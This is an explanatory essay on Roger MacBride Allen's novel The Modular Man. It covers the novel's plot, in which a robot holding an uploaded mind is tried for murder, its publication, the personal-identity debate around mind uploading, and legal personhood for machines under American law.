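# The Modular Man: Roger MacBride Allen's novel about an uploaded mind on trial

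## What is The Modular Man, and what happens in it?

*The Modular Man* is a 1992 science fiction novel by the American writer Roger MacBride Allen about a murder case that arises from uploading, which means transferring or copying a person's mind from a brain to a computer. David Bailey, a roboticist whose body is failing, moves his mind into Herbert, the robot that looks after his house. Bailey's body dies in the process, and the police arrest Herbert for killing him. Allen describes this as, in effect, arresting the victim for murdering himself. Bailey's widow, the trial lawyer Suzanne Jantille, defends the robot.

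### Allen and the book's publication

Allen was born in Connecticut in 1957, the son of the author Thomas B. Allen, and earned a journalism degree from Boston University in 1979. The biographical entry *Allen, Roger MacBride 1957-* lists jobs as a waiter, clerk, salesperson and telephone operator. His first novel, *The Torch of Honor*, came out in 1985. By the start of 1992 he had published seven novels, two of them with co-authors and most of them space adventures.

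One of the seven, *Orphan of Creation* (1988), has a theme close to that of *The Modular Man*. An anthropologist working in the United States digs up the bones of australopithecines, early relatives of modern humans. Slave traders had brought the australopithecines there, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Allen, Roger MacBride*, which praises the book's grasp of anthropology as a science. As evidence mounts that some australopithecines are still alive, the characters have to ask what a human being is, a question *The Modular Man* raises about a machine.

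The story was first published as a four-part serial in *Analog*, an American magazine of science fiction and articles about real science, in the issues dated February to May 1992. The issues went on sale before their cover dates. 45worlds' *Analog* lists the April issue, which contained part three, as appearing on 3 March and the May issue as due on 31 March. Broeck Steadman illustrated the conclusion in the May issue, according to FantLab's *Analog Science Fiction & Fact, May 1992*.

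Bantam Spectra, the science fiction line of Bantam Books, published the 306-page paperback in June 1992 at $4.99. The Science Fiction Book Club followed in October with the first hardcover. The index of the trade magazine Locus lists both editions and names Byron Preiss Visual Publications as the firm behind the project. Preiss's company, a packager that put books together for other houses to publish, held the copyright. The notes in Author Wars' *The Modular Man* give the copyright date as 1993 but the first printing as June 1992.

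The paperback was the fourth book of The Next Wave, a series that paired novels with science essays. The novels shared no characters or plots, but all were hard science fiction, which tries to keep its inventions consistent with known science. The cover copy, reproduced on FictionDB's *The Modular Man* page, offers readers two leading minds, one from science fiction and one from "science fact", on the possibilities of machine intelligence. Isaac Asimov wrote the science essay, which is about intelligent robots. The series did not last long. Sauve, in *The Modular Man, Roger MacBride Allen*, calls it "didactic", which suits a format that follows a story with a lesson. The serial had also appeared alongside science writing, since *Analog* mixed it with fiction in every issue.

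### The world of the story

Allen sets the novel in a fairly near future in which the distinction between people and machines has begun to fade. In a Goodreads review, a reader named Stacey notes that characters with artificial body parts are ashamed to admit it in polite society, and that others assume Suzanne must be ashamed of her condition.

A car crash before the book opens paralysed both Suzanne and her husband. Suzanne is quadriplegic. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls her paraplegic, which would leave her arms working, but her equipment makes more sense for the graver injury. She lives through what the novel calls a remote person, a robot body that a disabled human operates from a distance. Her biological body, which the novel calls a bio-body, wears a helmet that lets her steer the remote and see and hear through it. Touch is the only sense the remote does not give her.

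With the remote she can work, travel and appear in court. Strangers can tell what it is, however, and they disapprove.

Accounts of the book differ over what is wrong with David. According to the blurb from Ingram, a book wholesaler, on Fantastic Fiction's *The Modular Man* page, his body was badly injured in an accident, which fits the crash. Another Goodreads reader remembers a "terrible disease". Sauve and the biographical entry *Allen, Roger MacBride 1957-* say only that he is dying, which could fit either account. The accident seems the safer reading, because Ingram wrote its blurb to sell this particular book, whereas the Goodreads reader was writing in 2008 from memory of a novel read for a graduate class in 1997.

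### The mindload

David wants more than a remote. He has been working on what the novel calls a mindload, the movement of a human mind into a machine, which kills the human body if it succeeds. The two technologies look alike from outside because in both a person acts through a robot, but Suzanne's mind stays in her head and sends instructions to her remote, while David's mind moves into the machine permanently. If the procedure works as he intends, he no longer needs a living body and could in principle go on indefinitely, though this immediately raises the question of whether the mind in the machine is still David Bailey.

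David, an eminent scientist, uses Herbert, a machine he modified himself, as his new body. Allen describes Herbert as a household maintenance unit, but it is essentially a vacuum cleaner. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds farce in people seeking immortality as cleaning appliances. Herbert's appearance also makes the legal problem harder, because it lacks the human face that might win a robot some sympathy from a court before any legal argument began.

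Sauve lists euthanasia, immortality and the hoarding of wealth among the novel's subjects. The mindload raises all three, because anyone who undergoes it chooses the death of their living body, and an owner who never dies leaves nothing to heirs.

### The arrest and the trial

The book opens with the arrest of Herbert, a robot, for the murder of David Bailey, who had altered it before he died. As Allen describes it, the prosecutors believe that David is still alive, with his mind stored inside the robot they have charged.

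According to Allen, they want the court to rule that no machine can stand trial, because machines have no legal rights. Sauve describes the case more simply, as an attempt by political interests to convict the robot. The two accounts do not quite fit together, because a court that refuses to try Herbert cannot convict it. Allen's is more specific, and he wrote the book. His account also explains why the case matters beyond one household, since such a ruling would cover every machine, including any that held a human mind.

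Suzanne decides to defend Herbert herself, although he is accused of killing her husband. If the prosecutors are right about what is inside the robot, her client is her husband, and she is not a widow. She argues for a mind in a machine while appearing in court in a machine herself, watched by people who already think less of her for it. One Goodreads reader points out that, despite the title, the main character is a woman. The plot supports this, because David's decision starts the story but Suzanne has to fight the case.

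An astute journalist and a police officer help her. The officer has access to documents she could not otherwise have obtained, so part of her defence comes from inside the system that arrested her client.

From here the book is a courtroom drama. Sauve finds its style much closer to a legal thriller than to typical science fiction, and says that every subplot bears on the central theme, the artificial extension of human beings. He says nearly every chapter raises a new question about this theme and offers at least the start of an answer. He thinks there may be too many questions to untangle at once.

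Suzanne wins, a victory Sauve calls predictable despite a few twists. The proceedings end in confusion rather than an orderly ruling on the arguments, and that confusion leads to the recognition that David, in his new body, is human.

Suzanne dies when her bio-body dies, because her mind has never left it. The remote cannot save her, since it only relayed her instructions and sent back sights and sounds. David, whose own body died before the novel begins, remains in the vacuum cleaner.

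## Does David Bailey survive the move into the robot?

By the end of the novel, the court has accepted that the mind in the vacuum cleaner is human, but this doesn't settle whether that mind is David Bailey's or a new one with his memories. The answer depends on what the mindload moves and on what makes someone the same person from one day to the next, a problem philosophers call personal identity.

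### What a mindload moves

Descriptions of the novel use different words for what goes into Herbert. In Ingram's blurb Bailey transfers his consciousness, and in Sauve's review he downloads his self. Allen, in *Books by Roger MacBride Allen*, writes of a mind stored inside the robot. A stored mind could be a record of memories and habits, while consciousness is the experience of being someone, and a self is the person who has that experience. Saying that Bailey moved his self into Herbert therefore assumes that he survived.

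The novel is clearer about Bailey's body. Its death is part of a successful mindload, not a malfunction. Herbert can keep Bailey's mind going afterwards but cannot give him back a human shape.

### Moravec's robot surgeon

*Mind Children*, by the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec, gave a famous account of how such a transfer might work. It came out in October 1988, a little over three years before Allen's serial began, but the idea was already about a decade old. *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979), a survey of ideas about extraterrestrial life, quotes an early version of it.

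Moravec describes the operation in *Dualism Through Reductionism*. The patient is awake, with a numbed skull, next to a computer powerful enough to run a human mind. A robot surgeon opens the skull and scans a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface of the brain. It writes a program that imitates the clump and feeds the program the same inputs the living cells receive. Once the patient and the surgeon are satisfied that the imitation is accurate, the surgeon fits tiny relays around the clump and hands the patient a button. The simulation takes the clump's place for as long as the patient holds the button down. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the new connection permanent, removes the clump and starts on the next one.

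*Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, a short account of the method, describes a surgeon's manipulator that branches into billions of fingers, fine enough to monitor the exposed brain cells. In *Mind Children*, the robot surgeon works down to the brain stem, and the body dies when the robot lifts its hand out of the empty skull.

The body of Moravec's patient therefore dies because nothing is left in the head to run it. Removing the brain also makes the operation look like a move rather than a duplication, since there are never two complete minds at once. Halfway through, the one mind is partly in brain tissue and partly in the computer.

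Moravec does not think this slow route is necessary. For squeamish patients, he suggests a single scan of the whole brain, from which a machine builds the new person all at once. In another of his methods, a portable computer watches its owner for years, learns to imitate them, and takes over in a mechanical body when they die. He knows that many people would call the results mere copies, but he disagrees. Sauve's verb "downloads" suggests that Bailey's mindload is more like the scan than the surgery, though one verb in a review is weak evidence.

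Uploaded people can do much more in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article Moravec adapted from his book, than in Allen's novel. They can turn up a speed control to think a thousand times faster, keep backups on tape, and travel between computers by laser, while Bailey's new body is a vacuum cleaner. Moravec wants people to move into machines so that superintelligent robots do not leave them behind, but Bailey moves because his body is failing. He has more in common with a character Moravec mentions from Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, an old woman with advancing senility. She writes programs to replace her mental abilities as she loses them, and hopes to finish before she dies.

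*After Life* also has a domestic robot that distantly resembles Herbert. It vacuums a room that people are using, and stops after its owner tells it "bad!" a few times.

### Pattern or copy

Moravec calls his position pattern identity. He holds that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and that the flesh carrying it is "mere jelly". He compares a person to a sentence he types, which passes through his keyboard and circuits and ends up in many printed books but is still only one message. The message survives until every written copy is gone and nobody can remember it.

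*Mind Children* adds an argument from biology. Living bodies constantly replace their material, and nobody thinks a person dies when new cells replace old ones. If a person's memory and character can outlast the matter that carried them, they can also outlast a move into Herbert, and Bailey survives.

Both arguments have gaps. A body's pattern changes over the years along with its matter, so the biology does not show that survival depends on pattern. It might depend on an unbroken history instead. The comparison with a sentence is even weaker, because a sentence has no experiences to lose.

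The copy view starts from those experiences. Freitas describes a machine that records the contents of a brain and plays them into an artificial one. The new being talks and behaves exactly as the original did, and may not know that anything has changed. Freitas still thinks the original self is dead, and says he would hesitate to accept "such immortality by proxy". On this view, Bailey died with his body, and Herbert contains someone who remembers being him.

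Moravec describes his opponents as people who identify a person with a particular body. Freitas does not fit that description, because he thinks a person could survive the move into an artificial brain if the change were gradual enough. He quotes a scheme by Jonathan Boswell, a physicist at the University of Virginia, in which electrodes connect an ageing brain to a machine for many years. The brain and the machine come to share the thinking, and the shared mind carries on when the body dies.

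If Freitas is right, Bailey's survival depends on the method he used. He might survive gradual replacement but not the playing of a recording into Herbert. Nobody could check, though, because each simulated clump sends its neighbours the same signals as the living one it replaced. The patient would press the button and report no difference whether he was moving into the computer or slowly dying.

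### If the body had lived

Suppose the mindload had left Bailey's body alive. His mind would start running in Herbert, and the man in the bed would also wake up. Both would remember marrying Suzanne and say they were David Bailey.

On the copy view, the man in the bed is Bailey, because he still has Bailey's brain, and Herbert contains a copy. The same holds in the novel, where he dies, because the mind in Herbert is the same in every detail whether or not he wakes up. If it is a copy when he lives, it is hard to see how his death could make it the original.

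This case is harder for the pattern view. At noon there is one pattern in two places, and Moravec accepts that this means one person. But he also says that a person is a process, and processes diverge. By Tuesday the man and the robot have lived separate days and know different things. Moravec concludes that killing either of them at the instant of copying would destroy nobody, but that after a year they are two people and killing one would be murder. He doesn't say when one person becomes two, a question he considers about as hard as when a fetus becomes a person.

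The pattern view also has a logical problem. If Monday's Bailey is the same person as next year's man, and also the same person as next year's robot, then the man and the robot should be the same person. Moravec agrees that they are not. A defender of the pattern view could stop talking about sameness and say that Bailey has two successors with equally good claims. I think that is the best reply, but it gives up the idea that a mindload moves a person from one body to another.

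This problem doesn't arise in Allen's story, because a mindload kills the body. If the body dies at the moment of transfer, the man and the robot have no time to diverge. Moravec says that nobody dies in that case, because the surviving copy can still do or think everything the person might have. That is doubtful when the copy is a vacuum cleaner, although Bailey's own body was failing and he may have had few possibilities left.

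Robert J. Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* (2005) takes up a case that Allen avoids, in which the original person survives the copying. According to its publisher, Macmillan, Jake Sullivan copies his consciousness into an android, and the original Jake is left to die on the far side of the moon. The original then takes hostages and demands his rights as a person back.

The ending of *The Modular Man* favours the pattern view, because it treats the mind in Herbert as David in a new body. The premise also favours it, since even the prosecutors believe that the dead man is alive inside the robot. But the book doesn't support this view with an argument. The recognition of David's humanity comes out of confusion in the courtroom, and it doesn't establish that he survived, because a copy of Bailey could have human thoughts and feelings and still be someone who began to exist on the day Bailey died.

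Anders Sandberg (1999), who later co-wrote a technical roadmap for brain emulation, said in a mailing-list message that the story was not that great but raised a lot of interesting questions. It does seem to raise interesting questions about personal identity.

### Suzanne's remote body

Suzanne's case is the reverse of her husband's and doesn't raise the same puzzle. Her living brain stays in her skull, so on both views she is Suzanne wherever her remote is.

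The idea behind her remote was called telepresence by 1980. In *Telepresence* (1980), Marvin Minsky, who founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, imagined an operator wearing a jacket lined with sensors and small motors. Mechanical hands in another room, or on another planet, would repeat every movement of the operator's arms and fingers and send back images and touch sensations. Minsky thought engineers could develop this in 10 to 20 years for about $1 billion.

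One part already existed and resembles Suzanne's helmet. Steve Moulton, an engineer at Philco, put a television camera on top of a building and wore a helmet with a screen attached. When he turned his head, the camera turned too. Minsky writes that the wearer feels as if they are on the roof looking around Philadelphia, and that leaning over is "kind of creepy".

Touch was much harder. The first remote-controlled hands, built around 1947, used cables and pulleys that let operators feel some resistance. Later electric models were stronger and worked over greater distances, but operators could no longer feel that resistance, and engineers had to add motors to restore some of it. Minsky thought that true telepresence needed touch, pressure, texture and vibration, and complained that scientists knew very little about how touch works.

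Suzanne's remote lacks touch too. Minsky wanted instruments so much like our own hands that we would notice no significant difference. Her remote falls short of that standard, and she presumably has to watch its fingers to know whether they are holding something.

Allen's technology has to do more than Minsky's in another respect. Minsky's jacket copies the movements of its wearer's arms, but Suzanne is quadriplegic, so her helmet has to steer a whole body without arm movements to copy. Minsky did have a disabled operator in mind, because he took his first vision of remote work from Robert Heinlein's *Waldo*. Waldo has a disease that weakens his muscles, and he uses mechanical hands to run factories on Earth from a satellite. But he can still move, and his machines copy his movements.

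Minsky valued telepresence partly because it keeps operators out of danger. If a mine collapses, its owners lose six robots and no people. Suzanne has the same protection when she goes out in her remote, but the paralysed body she leaves behind is still vulnerable. Bailey no longer has a human body, and the danger to him is that someone might destroy Herbert.

### From artificial limbs to Herbert

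The novel makes it hard to say where a human being stops by placing several kinds of people who are partly machine between ordinary humans and Herbert. Characters with artificial limbs and organs keep their brains and much of their bodies. Suzanne keeps her brain but acts through an entirely artificial body. David has nothing biological left, and Herbert before the mindload was a machine with no human mind.

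Moravec uses similar reasoning in the passage that Freitas quotes. Once the mind is in the computer, he says, giving it new senses and limbs is no different from fitting artificial arms, kidneys or pacemakers.

Losing the brain, however, is a much bigger step on this scale than the others. An artificial arm or a remote leaves the brain in place, so the copy view is no objection to either. It is an objection in David's case because he, unlike Suzanne, no longer has his brain.

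Boswell's scheme would break even that step into smaller ones. His patient goes blind and finds he can see through a machine's cameras. Later he hears and touches through the machine, and eventually he starts to think with it. Suzanne has got as far as seeing and hearing. If she had also begun to think with her helmet, she might have outlived her bio-body, and Freitas would have had less reason to doubt her survival than her husband's.

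### Disability and shame

Stacey, the Goodreads reader who described the shame attached to artificial parts, enjoyed the book but objected strongly to its treatment of people on this scale. She was appalled by what she saw as its assumption that disabled people are, or should be, ashamed to go out in public. She accepts that Suzanne might feel this way, because her disability is new. But she says the attitude runs through the whole book, including the ideas that going out in a powered wheelchair harms people's health and makes them "less than" others, and she blames Allen for it rather than his characters. Stacey is not disabled herself, but she says she knows many people who are and that none of them is ashamed of it.

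In 2019, another Goodreads reader called the novel one of their all-time favourites and described it as a book about disabled people whom technology enables in different ways. The plot supports this description, since Suzanne needs the remote to conduct the defence as she does, and she is the heroine rather than someone for others to rescue.

Both readers can be right, but I find Stacey's objection stronger. Allen could be showing prejudice in order to criticise it, and the strangers who disapprove of Suzanne's remote may serve that purpose. That defence is less convincing for the idea that going out in a wheelchair is unhealthy, unless the book makes clear that the characters who believe it are wrong. The remote also gives Suzanne a great deal of freedom, but it does so by keeping her disabled body out of sight, which does nothing to challenge the belief that such a body should stay at home.

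### Brain emulation since the novel

Neuroscientists can now record both the structure and the activity of a small piece of a mouse's brain, which is something like Moravec's first step. The MICrONS Consortium (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos. The team then mapped the same region, about a cubic millimetre, with electron microscopes, and found more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. This scan was also fatal, because the team had to kill the mouse and slice up the tissue to map it. Simulations of a whole brain have reached the fruit fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled more than 125,000 neurons and correctly predicted which ones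 respond to certain tastes. Their model gives the neurons simplified, uniform properties and does not try to recover anything the fly had learned, whereas a mindload would have to carry over a lifetime of Bailey's memories.

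## Can the robot be tried for murder?

In Allen's description of *The Modular Man*, the prosecutors charge Herbert with murder but then, unusually, ask the court to rule that no machine can stand trial, because machines have no rights. They also believe that the man he allegedly killed is alive inside him. The description gives only the premise, so any account of what each side would gain from each ruling is an inference, and the lawyers in the novel may argue it differently.

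If the court rules that no machine can stand trial, the murder charge collapses. The prosecutors would be happy to lose this way, because the ruling would set a precedent covering every mind in every machine. Herbert would legally be an appliance, and erasing him later would count only as property damage. Suzanne, as his lawyer, would normally ask the judge to dismiss the case because a vacuum cleaner cannot commit a crime. That motion would save Herbert from a conviction, but he would lose any claim to be a person under the law.

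If the court lets the trial go ahead, that alone helps Suzanne's case, because defendants have rights. McClellan (2011), in *Out of the Chinese Room, Into the Courtroom*, an article on the legal status of conscious computers, argues that any entity facing criminal prosecution should have due process, meaning fair legal procedure. On that view, the prosecutors weakened their own case by bringing the charge, but a trial also means Herbert could be convicted.

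A conviction would get rid of one robot, but it would also put on record that a machine can form an intention and deserve punishment, which is close to calling it a person. The worst result for the prosecutors would be a finding that Bailey is alive. They believe he is inside the robot, but they have to keep that belief out of the case because proving it would suggest that nobody had killed him.

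### Who is in the dock?

The charge also depends on what Herbert is. If he is only a machine with nobody inside, then Bailey is dead but there is no one to accuse. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, explain that when an object causes harm, modern law either traces the harm back to a person, such as a manufacturer or owner, or treats it as an act of God. Here the harm traces back to Bailey himself, who modified Herbert and chose the procedure, so his death looks like a suicide or a failed experiment.

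If Herbert is Bailey, there is someone to accuse but no dead victim. Bailey has destroyed his own body, which may be reckless but is hard to call murder. The prosecutors themselves believe this version, and Allen's joke about a victim arrested for murdering himself comes from it.

The remaining possibility is that Herbert is a new person copied from Bailey. Only this version gives the prosecutors both a dead man and a different person to charge. But the new person did not exist when Bailey planned the transfer, so convicting him would be like convicting a baby because its mother died in childbirth. He would remember planning the transfer and might sincerely confess to it, even though another man made those decisions.

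A prosecutor might argue that the copy woke up in Herbert while Bailey's body was still alive, then did something that killed it. In that case, the copy would have killed a man. But this argument requires the two lives to overlap, and they don't if the body dies at the moment of transfer.

So the murder charge is weak whichever answer the court gives. People who expected to lose the case might still bring it to get the ruling, which makes Allen's account of the prosecution more plausible than Sauve's, in which the aim is a conviction.

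### Inheritance and people who never die

The court's answer would also affect who owns Bailey's house. If Herbert is a machine, he is part of the property that passes to Bailey's heirs, and Bailey's wife, Suzanne, might inherit him. If Herbert is Bailey, nobody inherits anything and the marriage presumably continues. If Herbert is a new person, he would have no claim unless Bailey's will named him, and even then he could take the money only if the law allowed him to own it. Alexander and colleagues mention leaving an inheritance to a robot and marrying one as things people cannot do with an object.

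Wealth hoarding would become a problem if many rich people did what Bailey did. Large fortunes break up when their owners die, because heirs divide them and governments can tax them. An owner who moved into a new machine whenever the old one wore out could keep a fortune growing indefinitely. A government might want the ruling Allen describes for that reason alone.

Ruling that a mindloaded person is an object would be a poor way to prevent endless fortunes. Corporations can also own property indefinitely, so a rich man could put his fortune into a company before his mindload and instruct it to maintain the machine that holds his mind. The ruling would also strip mindloaded people who have no money of every protection. A legislature worried about endless fortunes could tax them instead.

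### Murder and death in American law

Most American murder cases fall under state law, but the federal definition is short and makes a useful test. The U.S. Code defines murder as "the unlawful killing of a human being with malice aforethought". The Ninth Circuit's *16.1 Murder—First Degree (18 U.S.C. § 1111)*, a model jury instruction, adds premeditation for first-degree murder. After forming the intent to kill, the killer must have had long enough to be fully conscious of it and to consider the killing. A copy that came into existence as Bailey died had no time to do this and has only the memory of Bailey's premeditation.

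The definition of murder requires a human victim but does not specify what the killer must be. To decide that, a court could use the general federal definition of "person" and "whoever". *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) quotes this definition, which covers individuals, corporations, partnerships and several other kinds of organisation unless the context indicates otherwise. Federal law therefore accepts persons who are not human. But Herbert is not an organisation, so his best chance of qualifying is as an individual, and the court would again have to ask who is inside him.

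The law on death is less helpful to Bailey. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1980 model law that most states have adopted in some form, a person is dead if circulation and breathing have stopped irreversibly, or if all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem, have stopped irreversibly. Bailey is dead by either test once the mindload is over. The Act makes no exception for a mind that continues elsewhere, because that was not possible when the Act was written.

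A court could therefore find that Bailey is legally dead and also that he is sitting in the courtroom. The prosecutors would then have a dead human being even if Herbert is Bailey, but they would still have no murderer, because Bailey brought about his own death.

Moravec's robot surgeon shows how badly the Act fits such cases. It replaces the brain one clump at a time, so some brain function remains until the end. The patient would count as alive even when nearly all his thinking took place in the computer, and would legally die when the last clump was removed, though he might notice nothing. Alexander and colleagues cite a United Nations definition under which legal identity, the official record of who someone is, ends when the authorities register a death and issue a certificate. Bailey could therefore be awake and well in Herbert but have no legal identity.

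### What makes a legal person

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, the law professor Solum (1992) asked whether a computer program could ever be a legal person, a problem closely related to the one in Allen's novel. The article appeared in the *North Carolina Law Review* in April 1992, the cover month of the third part of the novel's serial.

Solum starts from the jurist John Chipman Gray's definition of a legal person as a subject of legal rights and duties, which can include nonhumans. Roman temples had rights, admiralty courts could find a ship "guilty", and in a 1925 case an appeal court appointed counsel for an Indian family's idol. These examples support Herbert's case less than they seem to. Alexander and colleagues point out that suits against objects, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), let a court decide who gets the goods, and nobody thought the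 wine had done anything wrong.

Solum then imagines a program that manages a trust, property that one party looks after for another's benefit. At first the program helps a human trustee. Later it invests so well that people setting up trusts require the human to follow its advice, and eventually someone sets up a trust with no human trustee. Solum asks how the law could hold such a program responsible. Insurance could cover carelessness but not theft, and nobody can jail a program.

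Whether that matters depends on why we punish. If the aim is deterrence, there is no need to punish a program that cannot steal. Another aim is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, but Solum doubts that trust software can deserve anything. Punishment might also teach the public a lesson, though it is hard to say what people would learn from watching a court switch off a program, or whether switching it off would be a punishment at all.

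Herbert is a much better candidate for punishment than the trustee. If the mindload worked, he can presumably fear a sentence and feel that he deserves it, and the public would learn a lesson from his conviction. But choosing a sentence is difficult, because life imprisonment could last indefinitely for a prisoner whose parts can be replaced.

Solum's other example is closer to the novel. An advanced AI sues its owner for freedom under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States. The owner can reply that the AI is not human, that it lacks something essential such as consciousness or feelings, or that it belongs to whoever made it. Solum compares the first reply to slaveholders' reasoning, but admits he has no answer for someone who says that being human is simply what counts.

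Solum expects that jurors who dealt every day with machines that acted as only conscious beings do would have little patience with the theory that it was all a simulation. In the imagined trial, the AI testifies that it is conscious. In a footnote, Solum notes that the owner would first object that the AI is an exhibit and not a witness, but he sets that problem aside. Suzanne could hardly do the same, because her client could be the defendant, the victim or the murder weapon, depending on which side is speaking.

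The ownership argument comes from John Locke, who held that people own what they make with their labour. Solum answers that parents make children but do not own them, so calling something property only restates the claim that it isn't a person. Bailey can answer more simply that he is his own maker if he is inside the machine he modified.

Solum concludes that there would be very good reason to treat AIs as persons if they behaved in the right way and if cognitive science showed that the processes behind the behaviour were relatively similar to those of a human mind. An accurate mindload should pass this test more easily than any AI in the article, because its processes are copies of a human being's. But passing would show only that there is a person in Herbert, and the murder charge depends on whether that person is Bailey.

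The article does not discuss uploading directly. The closest it comes is an extract from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, in which a recorded personality explains that it isn't human but responds like one. A footnote discusses the legal scholar Steven Goldberg's 1991 argument that self-aware computers might push courts towards defining death as the loss of the capacity for social interaction, because people would want some quality that still made humans unique. Solum finds this unconvincing, since a conscious computer might be sociable too. Under Goldberg's definition, though, Bailey might not be dead if he could still hold a conversation with his wife.

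James Boyle, a law professor at Duke University, returned to these questions in *The Line* (2024), a book about the boundary between persons with legal rights and objects, which covers corporations, animals, transgenic species and AI. In *About the Book*, Boyle promises to take films, novels and disputes over corporate personality as seriously as abstract philosophy, because people will draw on them to form new ideas of personhood. McClellan makes a similar but more pessimistic point, predicting that people asked about rights for machines may picture HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A story about a machine that holds the uploaded mind of somebody's husband might give jurors a different picture.

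*The Line* opens with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who told reporters in 2022 that he thought the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Boyle says that chatbots are not conscious, and asks what will happen when such claims become more credible. *Endowed by Their Creator?* (Boyle, 2011), an earlier work on the future of constitutional personhood, begins with a stem cell scientist instead of a computer. Biology tests the boundary of personhood differently from computing, since a transgenic animal may contain human genes without a human mind, while Herbert has a human mind, or a copy of one, and no human cells.

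### AI personhood in 2026

No court or government has recognised an AI as a legal person, according to Liebman, with one doubtful exception. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but it never released any documents, and the announcement was probably a publicity stunt. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, thinks some form of legal status for AI is likely eventually, partly because lawyers can argue by analogy with corporations.

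Some American states have moved to prevent this. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, by 50 votes to 17 in the House and 30 to 5 in the Senate. It forbids granting personhood to artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, nonhuman animals, and parts of the natural environment. In the Senate, James Patrick said of machines, "I love my tractor, I love my car, but they don't count." The bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of a tree that owned itself, an orangutan with rights, and a Texas brothel whose robots were about to get workers' rights. Liebman considers all three examples misleading.

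Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids any governmental entity, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood for a list of things including artificial intelligence, inanimate objects and weather. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged the law in January 2025, and a judge dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

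A 2023 North Dakota bill began as a similar ban that also covered corporations. Legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" for interpreting state law, so Liebman does not count it with the other two. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood, including marrying and owning property.

### Would these laws cover an uploaded human?

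The legislators were thinking about rivers, apes and robots, and nothing in the debates Liebman describes suggests that anyone considered a human being who had moved into a machine. The wording might still cover such a person. Herbert's casing is an inanimate object, and a prosecutor would say that whatever runs inside it is artificial intelligence. Idaho's statute defines neither term. Bailey's lawyer could reply that his client's intelligence is natural, acquired over a human lifetime, and that only its container is artificial.

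The lawyer could also argue that Idaho forbids the *granting* of personhood, and that Bailey would not be asking for a grant, since he was a person before the law existed. Alexander and colleagues draw a distinction that supports this reading. The law creates corporate persons but only recognises natural ones, such as human beings, who exist whether or not a statute mentions them. The state would answer that Bailey's personhood ended when he died, and the definition of death would support that answer.

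The first version of Idaho's bill denied personhood to "animals", which could have accidentally excluded humans. Nichols replaced it with a version that said "nonhuman animals" and protected the status of existing corporations. The law would therefore protect the personhood of a company that owned Herbert, but might not protect that of the man inside him.

Utah's wording is harder to get around because it bars recognizing legal personhood as well as granting it. It also defines legal personhood as having both rights and obligations, so a court that classed Herbert as an object or an AI could not easily hold him to any legal duty, including the duty not to kill. Allen's prosecutors would not need to ask for their ruling in Utah, because state law already more or less provides it.

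Bailey's best argument under the Ohio bill would be that he is a human being and the robot is just where he now lives. Walt Brooks, the bill's sponsor, told a Senate committee that it identifies personhood "as a human being", which would help Bailey if a judge accepted that he still was one. Suzanne would not have this problem, because her remote is an object but the woman operating it has a living human body. If a court classed Herbert as an AI system, the bill would prevent him from owning Bailey's house or remaining Suzanne's husband.

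## How does the novel compare with other robot fiction, and how was it received?

By 1992 the uploaded mind was a familiar idea in science fiction. SF Encyclopedia's survey of the theme, *Upload*, goes back to a 1943 story by Henry Kuttner and C. L. Moore in which a suicidal person's despair imprints itself on a supercomputer. It calls uploading a virtual cliché in the years after Vernor Vinge's *True Names* (1981). In 1976 Isaac Asimov had also written about a robot that wanted to be human. Allen's defendant belongs to both traditions, because he is an uploaded man who is legally a robot.

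### Three other novels

In Rudy Rucker's *Software* (1982), the robots, called boppers, have already taken their freedom and have their own society on the Moon. Cobb Anderson, a retired computer scientist, worked out how to give them free will and was tried for treason as a result. He is now old and poor, and he cannot afford to replace his failing artificial heart. A robot double of him offers him immortality, but the process destroys his brain to extract his mind as software. The computer that runs his mind is too big to fit inside his new robot body, so it operates the body from outside. In Allen's terms, Anderson gets both a mindload and a remote. The big boppers want to merge every robot's mind into their own processors. The little boppers want to remain individuals, and they fight a civil war over it rather than going to court.

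Janet Asimov's *Mind Transfer* (1988) has the premise closest to Allen's. It borrows the background of the robot stories that her husband, Isaac Asimov, wrote in the 1940s and 1950s, and adds a way to imprint human minds on robot brains so that old and sick people can have a second life. Adam Durant, born into a family that includes pioneering roboticists, lives, dies and continues as a robot. A conservative movement called biofundamentalism opposes the technique. Durant's claim to acceptance, like David Bailey's, presumably rests on the human life he has already lived, but he faces a political movement rather than a prosecutor. The Publishers Weekly reviewer (1988) liked the idea of a family chronicle with robots as relatives, but found the characters bland and the plot rushed, and regretted that the book did not develop the idea of a robot culture that doesn't imitate human culture.

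*The Positronic Man* (1992), which Robert Silverberg and Isaac Asimov expanded from Asimov's 1976 story "The Bicentennial Man", follows a robot that was never human. Andrew Martin starts as a household robot, as Herbert does. He makes a fortune from his gift for woodworking and wins his freedom and legal rights, then replaces his robotic parts with organic ones of his own design. He cannot replace his artificial brain, so he appeals to the World Court to declare him human. He succeeds only after he lets that brain decay, which means he will die. His case rests on how closely he has come to resemble a human being, including in his mortality. Publishers Weekly's 1993 review of the novel calls the original story a masterpiece and recommends rereading it instead of the novel, which it says has the same thin background at much greater length.

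### What difference an uploaded man makes

Andrew has to show, over two centuries, that a manufactured mind can create things, grieve and deserve freedom. But everyone had already accepted David as a person, with a wife and a career, so Suzanne can argue that he still exists.

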